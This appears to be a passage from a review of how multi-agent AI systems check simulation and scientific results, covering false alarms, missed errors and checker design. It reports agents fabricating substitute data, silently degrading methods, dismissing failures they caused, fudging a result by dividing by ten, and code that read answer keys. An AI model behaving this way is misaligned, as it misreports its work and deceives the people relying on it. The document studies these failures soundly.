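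Another of the team's corrections did not cause a crash but was only partly right. The user had asked for a load at the top corner of the right edge of an L-shaped part, at a height of 0.4. The Scientist agent put the load at the wrong horizontal position and spread it over heights from 0.2 to 0.4. The Validator moved it to the right edge and narrowed it to heights from 0.25 to 0.35. The paper presents this as a successful correction, but the Validator kept the Scientist's mistaken centre height of 0.3, and the narrower load no longer reaches the requested corner. Because the load points straight down, moving it down the edge may not change the overall design much, but it does change the problem near the corner.

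A correct fix can also leave traces of the error elsewhere. In *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026), a checking agent noticed that the code for a new figure assumed 20 measurements per case when some of the data had 100. The agent corrected the error bars, which shrank to a little less than half their original width, as they should with five times as many measurements. But the final paper still contained an obsolete claim alongside the corrected error bars.

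In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue reports that a reviewer raised issues in 8 of 15 correct solutions to ordinary software tasks. After other agents addressed the comments, one of the 15 no longer worked. In the one-round model, this puts fh, the share of correct drafts that checking breaks, at about 7%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 32%.

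Six of the eight comments reasonably asked only for more tests. In a run that Imbue describes in detail, the agent that received such a comment added the tests but also rewrote rounding code that nobody had questioned. This made one test fail, and the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes.

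## Wrong results that no check flagged in astrophysics and factory simulation

A missed error may leave no trace, because the program ran and no checker objected, whereas a false alarm leaves a complaint in the log that someone can later question. Two studies from 2026 found missed errors by comparing agents' results with reference answers that the agents did not have. One tested CMBAgent, a team of agents for cosmology, and the other single agents that build factory simulations.

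### How CMBAgent divides the work

CMBAgent has about 30 agents. For longer problems, it plans the research first (Xu, Sarkar and colleagues, *Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents*, 2025). A planner proposes a list of steps, and a plan reviewer critiques the list. A controller then hands out the steps one at a time. An engineer writes code, and a researcher interprets and summarizes results. An executor runs the code, and an interpreter reads the outcome. If the code fails, the interpreter suggests a repair and the engineer tries again, up to a set number of times. If the code runs, the controller normally moves on to the next step.

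The plan reviewer finishes before there are any numbers, and the interpreter mainly checks whether the code ran. The researcher can comment on the finished numbers only if the plan includes a step for it.

The one-shot mode skips planning and review. The task goes straight to the engineer, with or without help from a context agent, whose instructions contain the documentation for the software the task needs.

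### Fourteen calculations with known answers

*Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested both modes on eighteen tasks. Fourteen of these test the one-shot mode and use CAMB, a standard program that predicts patterns in the radiation left over from the early universe. Three systems attempted each task ten times: a single call to GPT-4o mini, CMBAgent without the CAMB documentation, and CMBAgent with it. The score is the accuracy of the input parameters multiplied by the accuracy of the resulting curve, or zero if there is no usable output file.

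CMBAgent scored 0.85 with the documentation and 0.15 without it, and the single call scored about zero. The documentation alone therefore accounts for the rise from 0.15 to 0.85. The often-quoted contrast between 0.85 and zero combines two changes, because the single call lacked both the documentation and the agents.

Using CMBAgent without documentation mostly turned visible failures into silent ones. The model alone produced no usable file in about 91% of its runs. CMBAgent reduced this to 38%, but in about 47% of its runs it set most of the parameters acceptably and still computed a wrong curve.

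Even with the documentation, two tasks failed almost every time. In one, most runs left out a setting that controls the units, which made the curve wrong by a factor of about 100,000. In the other, the agent averaged a quantity into a single number when it should vary with angular scale. These tasks scored 0.09 and 0.02, so the other twelve must have averaged about 0.98. Similarly, nearly all the errors that the finite element testers missed were on two tasks. A user can't tell from the overall score which tasks these are.

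### A galaxy that several answers fit

The other four tasks, for the planned mode, were inference problems, in which the agents estimate physical parameters from measurements. The agents used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which tries many parameter values, spends more time on those that fit the data better, and produces a range of plausible values for each parameter. Each problem had five runs.

In one problem, the agents had to infer the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 from how fast its stars and gas orbit. Dark matter forms a large halo around a galaxy, and its contribution v to the orbital speed at distance r from the centre follows from

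v² = G M(r) / r,  M(r) = M₂₀₀ m(cr/r₂₀₀) / m(c),  m(x) = ln(1 + x) − x/(1 + x)

Here G is the gravitational constant, M(r) is the dark mass within radius r, M₂₀₀ is the mass of the whole halo, and r₂₀₀ is the halo's radius, which grows with the cube root of its mass. The concentration c describes how strongly the mass is concentrated towards the centre.

The measured speeds cover only the inner part of the halo. A heavier halo with its mass more spread out can pull on that region about as strongly as a lighter, more concentrated one. For example, doubling the published mass and lowering the concentration from 6.8 to 4.6 changes v by less than 10% anywhere between 10 and 40 kiloparsecs from the centre (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years). This is called a parameter degeneracy. The two parameters can change together with little effect on the predictions, so the data mainly determine a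 combination of them.

One run reported a mass of 7.9 trillion suns, more than eight times the published 930 billion, and a concentration of 1.19, compared with the published 6.8 ± 2.0. The result looks sound because the code ran, the fitted curve passes acceptably close to the measured speeds, and the stated uncertainty in the mass is only about 15%. Across the five runs, the mass ranged from 10 billion to 8 trillion suns. One run reported elongated contours in its plot, a visible sign of a degeneracy, but no run flagged its values as doubtful.

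Rawat and Flek blame the degeneracy, which is probably only part of the explanation. Five correct runs on the same data should all report the same wide range of masses, but these reported very different masses, at least one with a narrow uncertainty. Some runs must also have contained a coding error, made a different assumption, or stopped searching too early.

A direct check for a degeneracy is to fix the mass at several values, refit the concentration each time, and compare the fits. If they are about equally good, the data can't determine the mass. Repeating the whole analysis would have exposed the disagreement between runs. The easiest check, whether the concentration lies within the plausible range of 2 to 30, would have flagged three of the five runs. *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (2025) describes a version of CMBAgent in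 which a model that can read images compares each new plot with a list of criteria. The plot of orbital speeds would probably pass such a check, but the plot of mass against concentration would fail if the criteria included the plausible range.

### Problems in the evaluation itself

Some of the faults that Rawat and Flek report are doubtful. In a task about supernovae, the agents estimated the share of dark energy in the universe almost exactly, but also reported an expansion rate of 69.99 ± 0.34 km/s/Mpc. Supernovae can't determine that rate unless their true brightness is already known, so the agents should have added a warning. But Rawat and Flek call fitting the rate an unauthorized addition, although the printed request includes it. They also say that the reported rate merely reflects the allowed range of 50 to 90, but in that case the uncertainty would be about 11.5, not 0.34. More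 likely, the distances in the data file already assumed a brightness, and the fit returned that assumption. Xu and colleagues had given CMBAgent nearly the same request and counted the task as solved on the first run.

In a task about planets, one run gave the logarithm of a mass as 4.94, which the evaluation lists as an inconsistent unit. If this is a natural logarithm, the mass is 140 Earth masses, which agrees with the published 127 ± 17. The people checking the agents may well have marked a correct result as an error.

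### Factory models that run and answer wrongly

In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 build simulation models of production systems from written descriptions. A discrete-event simulation jumps from one event to the next, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing, and estimates how much a factory will produce and how busy its workers will be. A single agent built each simulation model, using a simulator designed for agents. The researchers decided before the main runs what would count as a valid simulation model.

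A build-and-run gate checked that a model could be built and that a short run ended without an error or deadlock. The researchers then compared each model with their own reference. Throughput and utilization, the share of time that a machine or worker is busy, had to agree within 5%, and queue contents and waiting times within 15%.

Of 243 attempts, 207 produced valid models, six ran out of tokens, and 30 produced models that ran but gave wrong answers. The gate caught none of the 30. When the researchers planted 45 defects in correct models, the gate caught only four, all missing connections that stopped the line. Models with a wrong capacity or time unit still ran.

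Fifteen of the 30 silent errors were the same mistake. Two stations shared an operator who took breaks, and the agent stopped the stations during a break but not the operator. A part waiting for the break to end kept its operator, so the simulator counted the break as work. The operator's utilization came out as 0.94 instead of 0.88, while throughput and queue contents were correct. That difference, about half an hour in an eight-hour shift, could lead a manager to think the operator has almost no time to spare. The error is only about 7%, however, so these 15 models would probably have counted as valid with a 10% margin.

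The researchers later wrote eight behavioural checks that need no reference model. One tests whether any worker is busy while the station is stopped. Another uses Little's law, by which the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they spend there. Together the checks flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models and 21 of the 207 valid ones. Most of the false alarms came from the Little's law check in a task with a long queue, where the check's short run ended with many items still waiting.

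The checks were less general than the total of 16 detections suggests. The busy-worker check caught all 15 operator errors with no false alarms. The sixteenth detection was an accident, because the model had the wrong time unit but the Little's law check flagged it for an unrelated reason. The researchers also knew the agents' errors when they wrote the checks, so the checks would probably miss new errors more often.

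The remaining errors came mostly from misreading the description. Two models used hours where the description gave minutes, which made throughput 60 times too low. A model with this kind of error can still obey every conservation law, because it is internally consistent even though it doesn't match the factory described.

### An error in the experts' own model

The researchers also gave Opus 5.5 the much larger job of rebuilding a published model of a workshop that welds jackets, the steel foundations of offshore wind turbines. In the experts' model, the workshop needed 4.84 working days per jacket. The agent wrote three versions from scratch in SimPy, a Python library, for about $2 each, and they gave 5.11 to 5.14 days. An error in one version would not have made all three results about 6% higher, so the researchers went through the experts' model stage by stage. They found that one assembly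 operation occupied the crane in the wrong part of the building. Correcting this raised the model's result to 4.98 days.

The workshop had to finish one jacket every five working days. The original model showed it meeting that target with some slack, but in the corrected model it does so in only about half of the simulated runs.

The SimPy models were also wrong. Their average of 5.13 days was about 3% above the corrected figure, and the experts' 4.84 days was about 3% below it. The researchers had written the agents' description from the experts' model, so it contained the same mistaken crane rule. The disagreement showed that there was an error, but not which number to trust. After the researchers corrected the description, nine new models came within 0.4% of the corrected model. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the researchers had also changed two other rules to match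 the experts' model.

Agreement among attempts can mislead even more easily. In one of the small tasks, the request said that demand had doubled, but the supplied model already included the increase. All nine attempts doubled demand again, so comparing the nine resulting models with one another would not have revealed the error.

### Warnings that agents explained away

Sometimes a check exposes an error, but the agent finds another explanation for it. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tests 12 models on operating scientific programs through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, includes two clear examples. The agents had to calculate the drag on a cylinder in a flow, then find how many iterations a follow-up calculation needed to converge. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra did not select the cylinder's wall as the surface on which to measure the force, so the program reported zero drag.

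Kimi K3 treated the selection as suspect, corrected it, got 1,271.7 newtons and completed the task. Terra also treated zero as not credible, but it took the selection to be correct and the flow data to need checking. It then obtained 1,271.7 newtons from a stored report and continued without resolving the contradiction. The follow-up calculation stopped after one iteration instead of 27, and Terra recorded the result as its answer even though it had called that result inconsistent too.

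In another run, GPT-5.6 Luna found a peak speed of 16.2 metres per second in a channel where water entered at 1 metre per second. It had apparently typed the inlet speed as 11. It divided the peak by ten without looking for the cause. The result, 1.62, looks reasonable because the peak in a smooth channel flow is about one and a half times the average.

These cases are a small share of the failures. Of the 102 runs in this fluid-flow program that missed full credit, only two failed mainly because the agent misjudged such a check. Across the benchmark, 667 of 1,100 unsuccessful runs ended without the requested output, which anyone would notice. Rawat and Flek's conclusion that agents mainly fail silently therefore doesn't extend to all scientific work. It fits best where the agent can easily produce a file of the right form.

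### Invented data and unannounced simplification

*Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* describes two silent failures that are harder to excuse as misreadings. In "sophisticated fabrication", an outside data source returns an error and the agent makes up plausible data to replace it. In "silent degradation", the agent substitutes a simpler method without mentioning it. For the heated rod, an agent might fail to download a table of material properties and make up its own, or run a coarse grid when the engineer had asked for a fine one. A check that the program runs would pass in both cases.

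The paper's harness records every action and provides enough computing power to run simulations at their intended size, which removes one reason to simplify them. Its verifier starts without the first agent's conversation and can use a different language model. *Beyond Execution* (2026) proposes writing the method's constraints into a file before the run and then auditing the code against them. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, a log can show that the agent's account is false, but keeping a log doesn't ensure that anyone compares the two.

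### What a quiet checker tells an orchestrator

The factory study has enough runs to estimate how often wrong models go unflagged. Excluding the six attempts that ran out of tokens, 30 of 237 models were wrong. For each check, the table shows how many of the models it would let through were wrong.

| Check | Wrong models flagged | Valid models flagged | Wrong among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
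| No check | 0 | 0 | 30 of 237 (12.7%) |
| Build-and-run gate | 0 | 0 | 30 of 237 (12.7%) |
| All eight behavioural checks | 16 | 21 | 14 of 200 (7.0%) |
| Busy-worker check alone | 15 | 0 | 15 of 222 (6.8%) |

An orchestrator could learn nothing from the gate's approval about whether these models were right. When the behavioural checks found no problems, the risk of an error was lower by almost half, but only because one check happened to suit the most common error. An orchestrator that receives only "no problems found" can't tell these cases apart, so a checker should also report what it tested. Approval is least informative when the test relies on the same information as the work. In an image-alignment task in *OSWorld-Science*, Claude Fable 5.1 measured an average error of 2.8 pixels on the four points it had used for the alignment, but the error on 104 other points was 216 pixels.

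Removing the checkers would stop false alarms but also leave real errors unrepaired. Suppose, as in the one-round example, that an agent repairs half of the errors reported to it and breaks three in ten of the correct models it is told to revise. Acting on all 37 alarms from the behavioural checks would then repair eight wrong models and break about six valid ones. Removing the checks would keep those six valid but leave the eight wrong, with no alarm in the log to show where to look. Keeping only the busy-worker check would have done better than either, repairing seven or eight models and breaking none, but the researchers could identify that check only because they had reference models for every task.

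## Simulation systems whose checkers test the mathematics and physics

The build-and-run gate in the factory study approved all 30 wrong models because it tested only whether a model ran. A better-grounded checker can read the code and judge whether the output looks plausible, or it can test the result against something that must be true whatever the coder intended, such as the conservation of mass. The second kind of check is often safer, but physical laws and convergence rates hold only under certain conditions, and a checker that ignores those conditions will reject correct work.

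### A reviewer that has no reference answer

*Re4* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2025) describes a team of three language models that writes numerical programs from a short problem statement. The Consultant rewrites the problem, points out what makes it difficult, and proposes several methods. The Programmer chooses one and writes a Python program, and a tool runs it. The Reviewer reads the problem, the code and a report of the run, and returns "accept" or "revise" with a list of comments. Each comment has a category (runtime, structure or accuracy), a severity and a recommended change. The Programmer revises the code and the tool runs it again.

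The main tests were six differential equations: a steepening wave (Burgers' equation), gas bursting through a broken membrane (the Sod shock tube), two equations on a region with circular holes, and two flows of an incompressible fluid. The Reviewer had no reference solutions for these equations. Three models from 2025 served as Programmer in separate runs, with 12 runs per equation. GPT-4.1-mini was always the Consultant and Reviewer, so in a third of the runs it reviewed code written by the same model.

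The table gives the share of programs that ran and returned actual numbers, averaged over the six equations.

| Stage | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer alone | 41% | 44% | 44% |
| With the Consultant | 66% | 60% | 59% |
| After the first review | 77% | 73% | 65% |
| After the second review | 87% | 84% | 82% |

The Consultant's advice added 16 to 25 percentage points, and two rounds of review then added another 21 to 24. The Reviewer's contribution to the second gain is unclear because the Programmer also received the error messages directly and no team revised its code without a Reviewer. Cheng and colleagues cite another system, CodePDE, in which up to four rounds of self-debugging raised the share of working programs from 41.9% to 86.2%. CodePDE was tested on different problems, but the error messages may well account for much of the improvement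 in Re4 too.

Some of the working programs were inaccurate, although all of them count as successes in the table. After the second review, DeepSeek-R1's working programs for one of the flows had an average error of 18%, and its best had 0.9%. GPT-4.1-mini's working programs for the other flow had an average error of 19%, and its best had 1.9%.

Reading the code can reveal faults that a successful run does not. DeepSeek-R1's first program for flow through a channel computed slopes with a function that wraps around the edges of the grid, so it used values from the inlet to compute slopes at the outlet, as if the channel were a loop. Later versions used one-sided formulas at the edges, and their results for pressure and velocity along the channel were much closer to the reference.

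On the shock tube, the first review reduced the number of working programs from 10 to 8 of 12 with GPT-4.1-mini and from 7 to 5 with Gemini. Revised programs more often used higher-order methods, which are more accurate if all of the code treats the jumps and boundaries consistently but can fail if it doesn't. The second review raised the counts to 11 and 9, though the average error also rose slightly for all three Programmers. Cheng and colleagues attribute the rise in the velocity error to newly working programs that were less accurate than the rest, which is plausible because each average covers only the programs that ran.

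Mistaken corrections by the Reviewer may not have caused all four failures. The experiment forced two revisions in every run, even after an "accept", so the Programmer may have broken some programs that the Reviewer had approved. In normal use, Re4 can stop at the first "accept". The published results don't include the Reviewer's decisions, which would show whether its corrections caused the failures.

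Another task was to solve a set of linear equations so sensitive that rounding errors can ruin the answer. On this task, the Reviewer did see the error against the exact solution. After revision, the share of methods accurate to within 1% rose from 0% to 57% with GPT-4.1-mini and from 11% to 46% with DeepSeek-R1. These are good results, but they come from a problem with a known answer, which engineers rarely have.

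### Checking the problem before running the program

Some faults are visible before anything runs. If the engineer in the rod example forgot to give the starting temperature, any program that returned an answer would have to use a made-up value. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a checker that looks for such faults. A Plan Agent first turns the request into a file that states the region, the equations, the boundary conditions, the initial conditions, the quantities to compute and the tolerated error.

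The Judge Agent then checks that the units agree and that the boundary and initial conditions are complete and compatible. It also tests whether the problem is well-posed, meaning that it has exactly one solution and that the solution changes only a little when the data change a little. The same check covers the numerical method, including limits on the time step like the one for the rod. Two further checks classify the problem and estimate how much computation it needs. If a check fails, the team redesigns the calculation up to three times or rejects the problem and gives a reason. After the run, the Judge checks the result for violated conservation laws, broken symmetries and impossible values.

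The Judge also attaches an error bound:

total error ≤ L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + …

Each ε is the numerical error of one stage of the calculation, and each L is the largest factor by which later stages can magnify that error. An error of 0.001 that later stages can magnify at most fivefold contributes 0.005.

The bound covers only the numerical error, and Yang notes that it depends on a correct specification. If the Plan Agent made the rod's diffusivity ten times too small, the Judge could certify the wrong answer of 20 °C with a very small error bound.

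Yang tested the system on 134 cases. Without the Judge, it gave silently wrong answers on 56 (42%). The checks before the run reduced this to eight (6%), and the audit reduced it to two (1.5%). Both are at bifurcations, where a problem acquires more than one solution. For example, a perfectly straight column under a heavy load satisfies the equations by staying straight, but a real column buckles to one side. Yang's list of test inputs includes three silently wrong cases that the audit missed, so the final count should probably be at least three.

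The best evidence comes from 72 of the cases, six from each of twelve outside scientists who had already solved them. A coordinator with no tie to Yang's company collected the problems before any run began. The team solved 64 (89%) with the Judge and 38 (53%) without it. The well-posedness check mattered most, and removing it alone lowered the number solved to 50.

As with Re4, removing the checker also removed the extra attempts, so the 36-point gap measures the combined effect of checking and redesign. Yang is the paper's only author and founded the company that develops the system. The paper names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model in one place and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another, which makes the results harder to reproduce. Three outside researchers successfully repeated the 12 development problems, but Yang had designed the checks on those problems.

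### Physical laws that hold only on average

A metal consists of many small crystals called grains. When the metal is hot, large grains grow while small ones shrink and disappear, so the number of grains falls. *AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) presents a team of six agents that simulates this process with MOOSE, an established finite element framework. The Reviewer agent checks whether the run finished, and the Skeptic agent tests whether the result obeys the physics.

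For grain growth, the Skeptic applies four tests to each run. The run must start with the requested number of grains, never gain grains, and reach its end time. The value of 1/N, where N is the number of grains, must also increase linearly with time, with an R² of at least 0.90. (R² measures how closely points follow a line, and 1 is a perfect fit.) For sets of runs at several temperatures, the growth rate must also rise with temperature in the expected way.

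On 25 grain-growth tasks, the team produced valid input every time. Nineteen runs finished with fewer grains than they started with, and the Skeptic accepted 15. The benchmark gives little evidence that the Skeptic removes runs with plausible numbers and wrong physics, which is the role Manna and colleagues give it. Six of the ten rejected runs never finished, which the Reviewer's simpler check could also have detected. The other four finished, and Manna and colleagues describe them as coarsening correctly and falling marginally short of the R² threshold.

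Those four rejections may well be false alarms, and a demonstration with only 15 grains suggests why. At 450 K, the number of grains fell from 15 to 13, with an R² of 0.749. In a simulation from human-written input, it also fell from 15 to 13, with an R² of 0.750. Grains disappear one at a time, so the count has at most three levels: 15, 14 and 13. For a count with n levels, sampled evenly in time, a straight-line fit can't have an R² above 1 − 1/n². That limit is 0.89 for three levels, so no such run could pass the test, however good its physics.

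A human-written run at 600 K, with an R² of 0.804, would also fail the test. At 300 K no grain disappeared in either version, which is expected because the runs were short and the grain boundaries move about 20 times more slowly than at 450 K. But the test would reject these runs too, because it requires a positive slope.

The straight-line law describes the average behaviour of many grains, so the test needs enough of them. In a later set of 1,000 simulations, Manna and colleagues used a run only if its grain count had fallen to 60% of the original or less and had passed through at least five distinct values. With five values, R² can reach 0.96, which is high enough for a sound run to pass.

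In a second type of simulation, an alloy of iron and chromium separates into regions rich in one metal or the other. The total amount of chromium can't change, so the Skeptic allows a drift of only one part in 100,000 for numerical error. Failing this conservation test would be much stronger evidence of a fault than an R² of 0.89. The Skeptic also requires the free energy to fall overall and the composition to approach the known equilibrium values. In the one run that the paper reports, the total drifted by 0.63 parts in 100,000, and the run passed all three tests.

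### When a second-order method looks first-order

The same difficulty affects the grid refinement test from the rod example. Suppose a checker runs the rod program on two grids and compares the results with the exact solution. The error is 0.0400 on the first grid and 0.0102 after halving the spacing, with the time step reduced to match. If the error is proportional to hᵖ, where h is the spacing and p is the order of the method, then

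2ᵖ = 0.0400 / 0.0102 = 3.92, so p = log₂ 3.92 = 1.97

An observed order close to two fits a second-order method. It is rarely exactly two, because smaller error terms also contribute. If no exact solution is known, the checker can solve the problem on three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before, and measure how fast the differences between successive solutions shrink.

Suppose the checker applies the same test to a correct second-order program for the Sod shock tube. The gas contains a shock, a sudden jump in density and pressure. A grid can't represent a jump exactly, so the program spreads it over a few cells. Halving the spacing makes those cells half as wide but doesn't reduce the errors in their values. The table shows a jump of height 1 spread over two cells, each with an error of 0.5. It omits the small errors elsewhere.

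| Measure of error | 100 cells | 200 cells | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 1 |
| Root mean square | 0.0707 | 0.0500 | 0.5 |
| Largest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A checker that requires an order of 2 would reject this program by any of the three measures. Its report would look convincing because it would list a measured order of 1 next to an expected order of 2. A coder that believed the report might remove the limiter, the part of the code that switches to a cruder formula near a jump to prevent false oscillations. The program would then oscillate around the shock, and its order would still not reach 2.

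To avoid this, the checker has to account for whether the true solution contains a jump and which measure of error it is using. The equation alone may not be enough to predict the order of convergence. The Burgers problem in Re4 includes a little viscosity, which makes its exact solution smooth, so a checker could reasonably predict second order. But the steep front is only about 0.01 wide in a region of length 2, so on a grid of 100 cells the whole front fits inside one cell and behaves like a jump. The order approaches two only when the cells are several times smaller than the front.

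It is fairer to test the program first on a smooth problem with a known solution, where second-order convergence is a reasonable requirement. On the shock tube, the checker can then require the average error to converge at about first order, and separately check the shock's speed and the total mass.

A checker can also miss an error by assuming the wrong order of convergence. An error bound computed for second-order convergence assumes that halving the grid spacing cuts the error to a quarter. Near a shock, the average error only halves, so the bound is too small and the checker may approve a result that is outside the tolerance.

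### Keeping a wrong correction from spreading

Even well-grounded checks raise false alarms, so it helps to limit what the system can do in response. In AutoMOOSE, the Skeptic reports faults but never repairs them. A separate recovery program can make only certain changes, such as halving the first time step, refining the grid or running for longer. It tries at most three times, and the new run has to pass every test again. A false alarm that leads only to a longer run uses extra computing time but doesn't change the physics.

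*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) limits the damage from errors by building a finite element model one step at a time. A planning agent divides the work into steps, such as creating the mesh or applying the load, and writes down each step's objective, its method and how to verify it. An execution agent carries out each step on a temporary copy of the model. It checks first that the software ran without an error and then that the copy has the intended properties, for example by counting elements or looking at an image of the load. The step becomes part of the real model only if both checks pass, so a correction that breaks something doesn't affect later work if the checks detect the problem.

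When a check fails because of a mistake in an earlier, committed step, the agent removes the faulty part, recreates it, and rebuilds whatever depended on it. This repair can easily break things that were right, so the agent checks the current step and also compares every affected item with the configuration that last passed a check. In the plate example from Tian and Zhang, if an earlier step had recorded the top and bottom edges as free, the agent would have reason to question a later repair that clamped them.

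This protection depends on the quality of the checks. If the agent approves a wrong step, the error enters the model and becomes part of the "last verified configuration". The agent doesn't re-audit earlier steps unless a later check points back to them. A false alarm can also lead the agent to change a correct step until it satisfies a mistaken check, although it has to ask the engineer after a fixed number of failed attempts.

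Lei and colleagues ran MarkovSim three times on each of six benchmark problems, with another agent playing the engineer, and 16 of the 18 runs passed. This result measures the whole system, so it doesn't show how many wrong corrections the temporary copies stopped.

### Who set the tests, and how often sound work failed them

Yang's 72 tasks are the only large set here in which outside scientists brought their own problems and judged the answers. The other 62 of Yang's 134 cases are 12 development problems and 50 inputs designed to test the system's limits. Cheng and colleagues took their six equations and reference solutions from a published benchmark, which guards against tailoring the problems to Re4, but they acknowledge that the models may have seen standard solutions in training. They judged another task, the flow around a cylinder, only by whether the result looked physically reasonable.

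Manna and colleagues wrote the 25 tasks and the pass criteria for AutoMOOSE, and fixed the criteria in advance. They report that the Skeptic accepted exactly the 15 runs that met the criteria, and treat this as independent support. But the agreement was nearly automatic, because the Skeptic's checks and the pass criteria include the same R² threshold and both require the run to finish.

False-alarm rates are harder to determine from these results. Cheng and colleagues give none for Re4's Reviewer. The Skeptic rejected 4 of the 19 finished runs, which would be a false-alarm rate of 21% if all 19 were physically sound, but nobody has established that they were.

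Yang reports a false-positive rate of 1.4% for the Judge's audit, which counts the one flag that remained after consultation, out of 72 tasks. But the audit flagged six of the 64 solutions that the study counts as correct, and the other five flags went away only after someone looked into them. Under the one-round model's definition, all six are false alarms if the solutions were right from the start, which gives a rate of about 9%. The audit raised no flags on 200 medical scans, so its false-positive rate on that routine kind of problem is probably below 2%.

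Neither figure includes the checks before the run. The 58 tasks that passed every check needed 1.4 redesigns on average, and Yang doesn't say how many of the rejected designs were sound. Some probably were sound, because the team solved 38 of the 72 tasks without the Judge.

Measuring these rates would take little new work. Yang has the experts' solutions to the 72 tasks, and Manna and colleagues have 100 simulations made from human-written input. Running each checker on work that people have confirmed to be correct, and counting the rejections, would measure its false-alarm rate.

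## Quick and slow checks compared

An engineer who distrusts a checker's first answer can ask for a slower check in at least three ways. For the heated rod, the checker could reason for longer about whether 32 °C is plausible, review the same program several times, or run the program on a finer grid and compare the results. Only the finer grid gives the checker new information. The published measurements favour running code, support longer reasoning in a few settings, and give little support to extra rounds of discussion.

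### Agents that run their own checks

Terminal agents type commands into a computer's command line, so they can test a program as soon as they have written it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* studied ten of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, over three attempts at each of 89 tasks. One task was to complete a mathematical proof so that a compiler accepted it.

To judge a check, the researchers needed to know whether the work was already right when the agent checked it. Three language models read each log, marked when the agent first had a complete solution (a "candidate"), and labelled what the agent's first round of checks showed. The researchers then rebuilt each candidate in a fresh environment and ran the official grader on it.

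| Rate | Definition | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Wrong candidates whose checks showed an error | 61.43% |
| Correct pass | Right candidates whose checks showed no error | 90.25% |
| Precision of an error signal | Error signals that came from wrong candidates | 92.65% |
| Reliability of a pass | No-error signals that came from right candidates | 51.52% |
| Repair | Detected errors that the agent had fixed by the end | 49.36% |

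An error signal is anything in the output that contradicts the task, whether or not the agent notices it. The agents therefore noticed at most 61% of the errors in that round, and some of the failed repairs may be cases where an agent missed an error signal in its output. The agents checked 99.5% of their candidates in some way without being told to, so telling them to check would have changed very little.

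The error signals had high precision partly because the agents were often wrong, with only 32% of the candidates right. As in the one-round example, false alarms tended to make up a larger share of the alarms for stronger coders. Precision was 99% for Qwen3.5-9B, which started with 12% of its candidates right, and 85% for Opus 4.8, which started with 49%.

In the one-round model, these averages give a = 0.32, d = 0.61, r = 0.49 and a false-alarm rate f of just under 0.10. They don't give h, the chance that acting on a false alarm breaks correct work. The study reports a limit on right-to-wrong changes only for three Qwen models after retraining, where they happened in fewer than 2% of runs. This barely narrows h, because only about 23% of those models' candidates were right. Even if checks flagged one in ten of these and the agent broke every one flagged, only 2.3% of runs would change from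 right to wrong.

The value of h matters little for agents that start with so many errors. Even if every false alarm ruined a correct candidate, checking would still raise the accuracy of agents that start below 76%, and the best agents here start at 49%.

The model also underestimates how much the agents improved. Applied to each agent separately, and assuming that false alarms do no harm, it predicts an average final accuracy of 50.4%, but the actual average was 57.3%. This is probably because the detection rate covers only the first round of checks, and the agents kept working even when that round found no errors. To reach 57.3%, they must have fixed roughly a quarter of the errors that the first round missed. Later rounds can evidently help when an agent is running code.

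The stronger agents' errors were harder to detect but easier for them to repair. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 50% of its wrong candidates, compared with 70% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.5 repaired 75% of the errors it detected, and Qwen3.5-9B repaired 24%. This fits the earlier hypothesis that stronger models make deeper errors, but not its claim that those errors resist correction.

These rates come from agents checking their own work on command-line tasks, so they may not apply to a separate checker in a simulation team. The labels are also imperfect. On 20 logs that people had reviewed, the three labelling models agreed fully with the human labels in 77% to 87% of cases. The study has no unchecked runs for comparison, because nearly every agent checked nearly every candidate.

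### Reviewers with and without the code

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, led the experiment. Most of the studies involved training or probing small language models, so a reviewer could check the results by running code.

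One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its referees, who read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the weakness. The journal's editor, also an agent, remarked that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If disclosing a weakness counts as correcting it, all ten of those objections were false alarms. In that case, if half the drafts were broken, only 11 of 21 such objections would be right, which is little better than chance.

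When a credit outage stopped the referees, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found within 15 minutes that none of the code matched its submission's claims. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. This quick check worked because the editor read the code itself instead of a description of it.

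A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms rated major, 77 (49%) overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 rated minor (20%). A team that ran such scripts before revising would know which criticisms affected the result. The other 175 criticisms may still have been right, even though they didn't overturn the main conclusion.

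Running code was less useful for showing what the numbers meant. Agents recomputed main findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested, but a study with leaked answers could pass the same check. One agent looked for such a leak in its own submission and found one. Without the leaked answers, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, agents misread it as proof that there was no effect. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) likewise reports that the agents' research was rigorous but still needed human guidance.

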